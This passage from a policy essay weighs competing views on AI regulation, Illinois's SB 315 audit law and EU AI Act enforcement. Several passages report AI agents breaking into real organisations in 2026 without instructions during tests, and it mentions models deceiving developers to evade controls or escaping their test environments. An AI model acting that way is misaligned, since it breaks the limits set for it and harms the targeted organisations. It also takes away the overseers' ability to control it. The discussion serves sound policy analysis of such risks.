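- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal misuses.
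- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the more justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out precaution, but they want governments to consider less restrictive ways to address the same risk.

Their preferred alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. Being able to restore its records after an attack helps a hospital whether the attacker is an AI agent, a criminal or a foreign army. For such a measure, *p* is the chance of any of these attacks, so the measure is easier to justify than one against AI alone.

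By contrast, they think keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands would require drastic measures. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and they worked as well as they did partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous AI from spreading, a government might have to license each release and ban downloadable models.

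Earlier restrictions also went too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making online. The American government restricted exports of software for encryption, a technology that later made online banking possible.

This standard is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much more justification each feature requires. It also compares restrictions with a resilience programme that may never exist. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience needs many agencies and legislators to work together, and that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. If hospitals won't get money to protect themselves, a restriction that gives them a few more months may be worth more than the essay implies. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that testing models before release could give defenders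 time to prepare.

Their second feature also fits some dangers better than others, because it assumes that somebody else misuses a company's product. When AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026 without instructions to do so, the companies and institutes running the tests were directly responsible, and the harm had already happened. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, a rule about how companies test their models needs much less justification than a rule about what they may sell.

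### Harm that comes too fast

Waiting for demonstrated harm works when the first cases are small and governments can respond before they grow. Job losses are probably like this, since employment figures come out every month and a government can extend unemployment benefits fairly quickly. An engineered pandemic is different, because the first one could kill millions.

Governments also need time to prepare, as Winter and Bullock point out, because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing suitable laws takes years. They think that if this work starts only when the danger is unmistakable, the best time for a proportionate response will probably have passed. They add that institutions tend to underestimate exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing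 by roughly 25 per cent a year. If damage from AI attacks doubled every four months and a government took two years to respond, the damage would be 64 times as large by the time it acted. Few trends continue at such a rate for long, but even three doublings would make the damage eight times as large.

This is a good reply to anyone who would do nothing until harm occurs, but it doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to invest in resilience now. It also doesn't justify every restriction. Even when harm could be sudden and waiting is unsafe, people still have to compare a measure's drawbacks with the loss it would prevent.

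The strict version of the precautionary principle skips that comparison. It forbids any activity that might endanger the public until whoever wants to do it proves it is safe. Winter and Bullock object that this would prohibit every revolutionary technology and ignores the harm a ban can do. The European Union uses a milder version, which considers the costs of both regulating and failing to regulate.

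### Preparing without yet restricting

Winter and Bullock propose a middle course in which governments avoid strict rules for now but rapidly build the ability to make and enforce good ones. They assume there is a real possibility that AI will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. They also assume that nobody knows what the risks and benefits will be, that a technology with AI's military uses will eventually need some oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years.

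Under their plan, AI companies would report safety test results to a government office, and the law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers. Governments would hire more technical experts and help companies protect their models from theft. Legislators could also write rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. Such measures place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that an American reporting rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Even a very low probability of serious danger would justify such a small burden, and the measure lets a government learn more before choosing more burdensome ones.

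The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation. They argue that even if a policy had a 95 per cent chance of being a waste, a 5 per cent chance of some positive impact would justify its cost "a thousand times over". For that to be true, the benefit would have to be 20,000 times the cost. A billion-dollar programme would need to produce $20 trillion in benefits, roughly two thirds of what the United States produces in a year. Preventing a catastrophe could be worth that much, but most policy improvements are not. A much smaller benefit would justify a moderate budget, since a programme with a 5 per cent chance of success breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost.

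A government that has new powers may be tempted to use them too soon, or against its opponents. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their plan because of this risk, citing the American government's apparent use of such powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. A more basic limitation is that preparation alone averts almost no harm. A government office could have excellent reports about a dangerous model and still do nothing, so the plan's value depends on whether officials would act on what they learned.

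### Where the rules of 2026 put the burden

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

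From 1 January 2027 these companies must file a statement of who owns and runs them. From 2028 they must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An outside auditor must check each year that they comply.

The act makes companies supply information, but they don't have to prove that a model is safe. The auditor checks whether a company has met the act's requirements, and a company could meet them all with a weak plan. The state does not approve models before release. The attorney general has to sue to penalise a company that breaks the rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

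Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the break-ins of July 2026 would probably not have qualified. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

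Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. That is a weak objection to this law, because very few start-ups reach its $500 million revenue threshold. For the companies it does cover, an audit would not have to achieve much to be worthwhile. If it cost $2 million a year and cut a $1 billion loss by a tenth, it would be worth paying for whenever the yearly chance of that loss was above 2 per cent.

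Congress may still change what states can require of AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand, but had not released the full text by the end of the month. The White House accord that six technology companies joined in September also asks for outside audits, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* notes that it is voluntary. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal law in early December.

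The European Union puts more of the burden on developers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can ask a company for the documents needed to show that it complies, and can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. Fines for poor safety precautions can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* ("Brussels demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic over AI attacks").

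The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission opens investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI") reports a Commission official's reply that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out of its test and affects the European market. On that interpretation, the Commission would enforce the rules on a test only after the test had failed to contain the model.

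Requiring developers to present a safety case before training a model would put nearly the whole burden of proof on them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has long required one for offshore oil platforms. Neither Illinois nor the European Union makes AI companies prove that a model will be safe before they train it. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so a full safety case might be impossible to write before training, and the requirement could amount to a ban. Such a drastic measure would need either a high probability of harm or an enormous potential loss to justify it.

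A narrower safety case would be much easier to defend. Before testing how well a model can hack, a company could be required to show that the test machines cannot reach the internet and that someone who can stop the run is watching. This would cost little and address a failure that happened several times in 2026.
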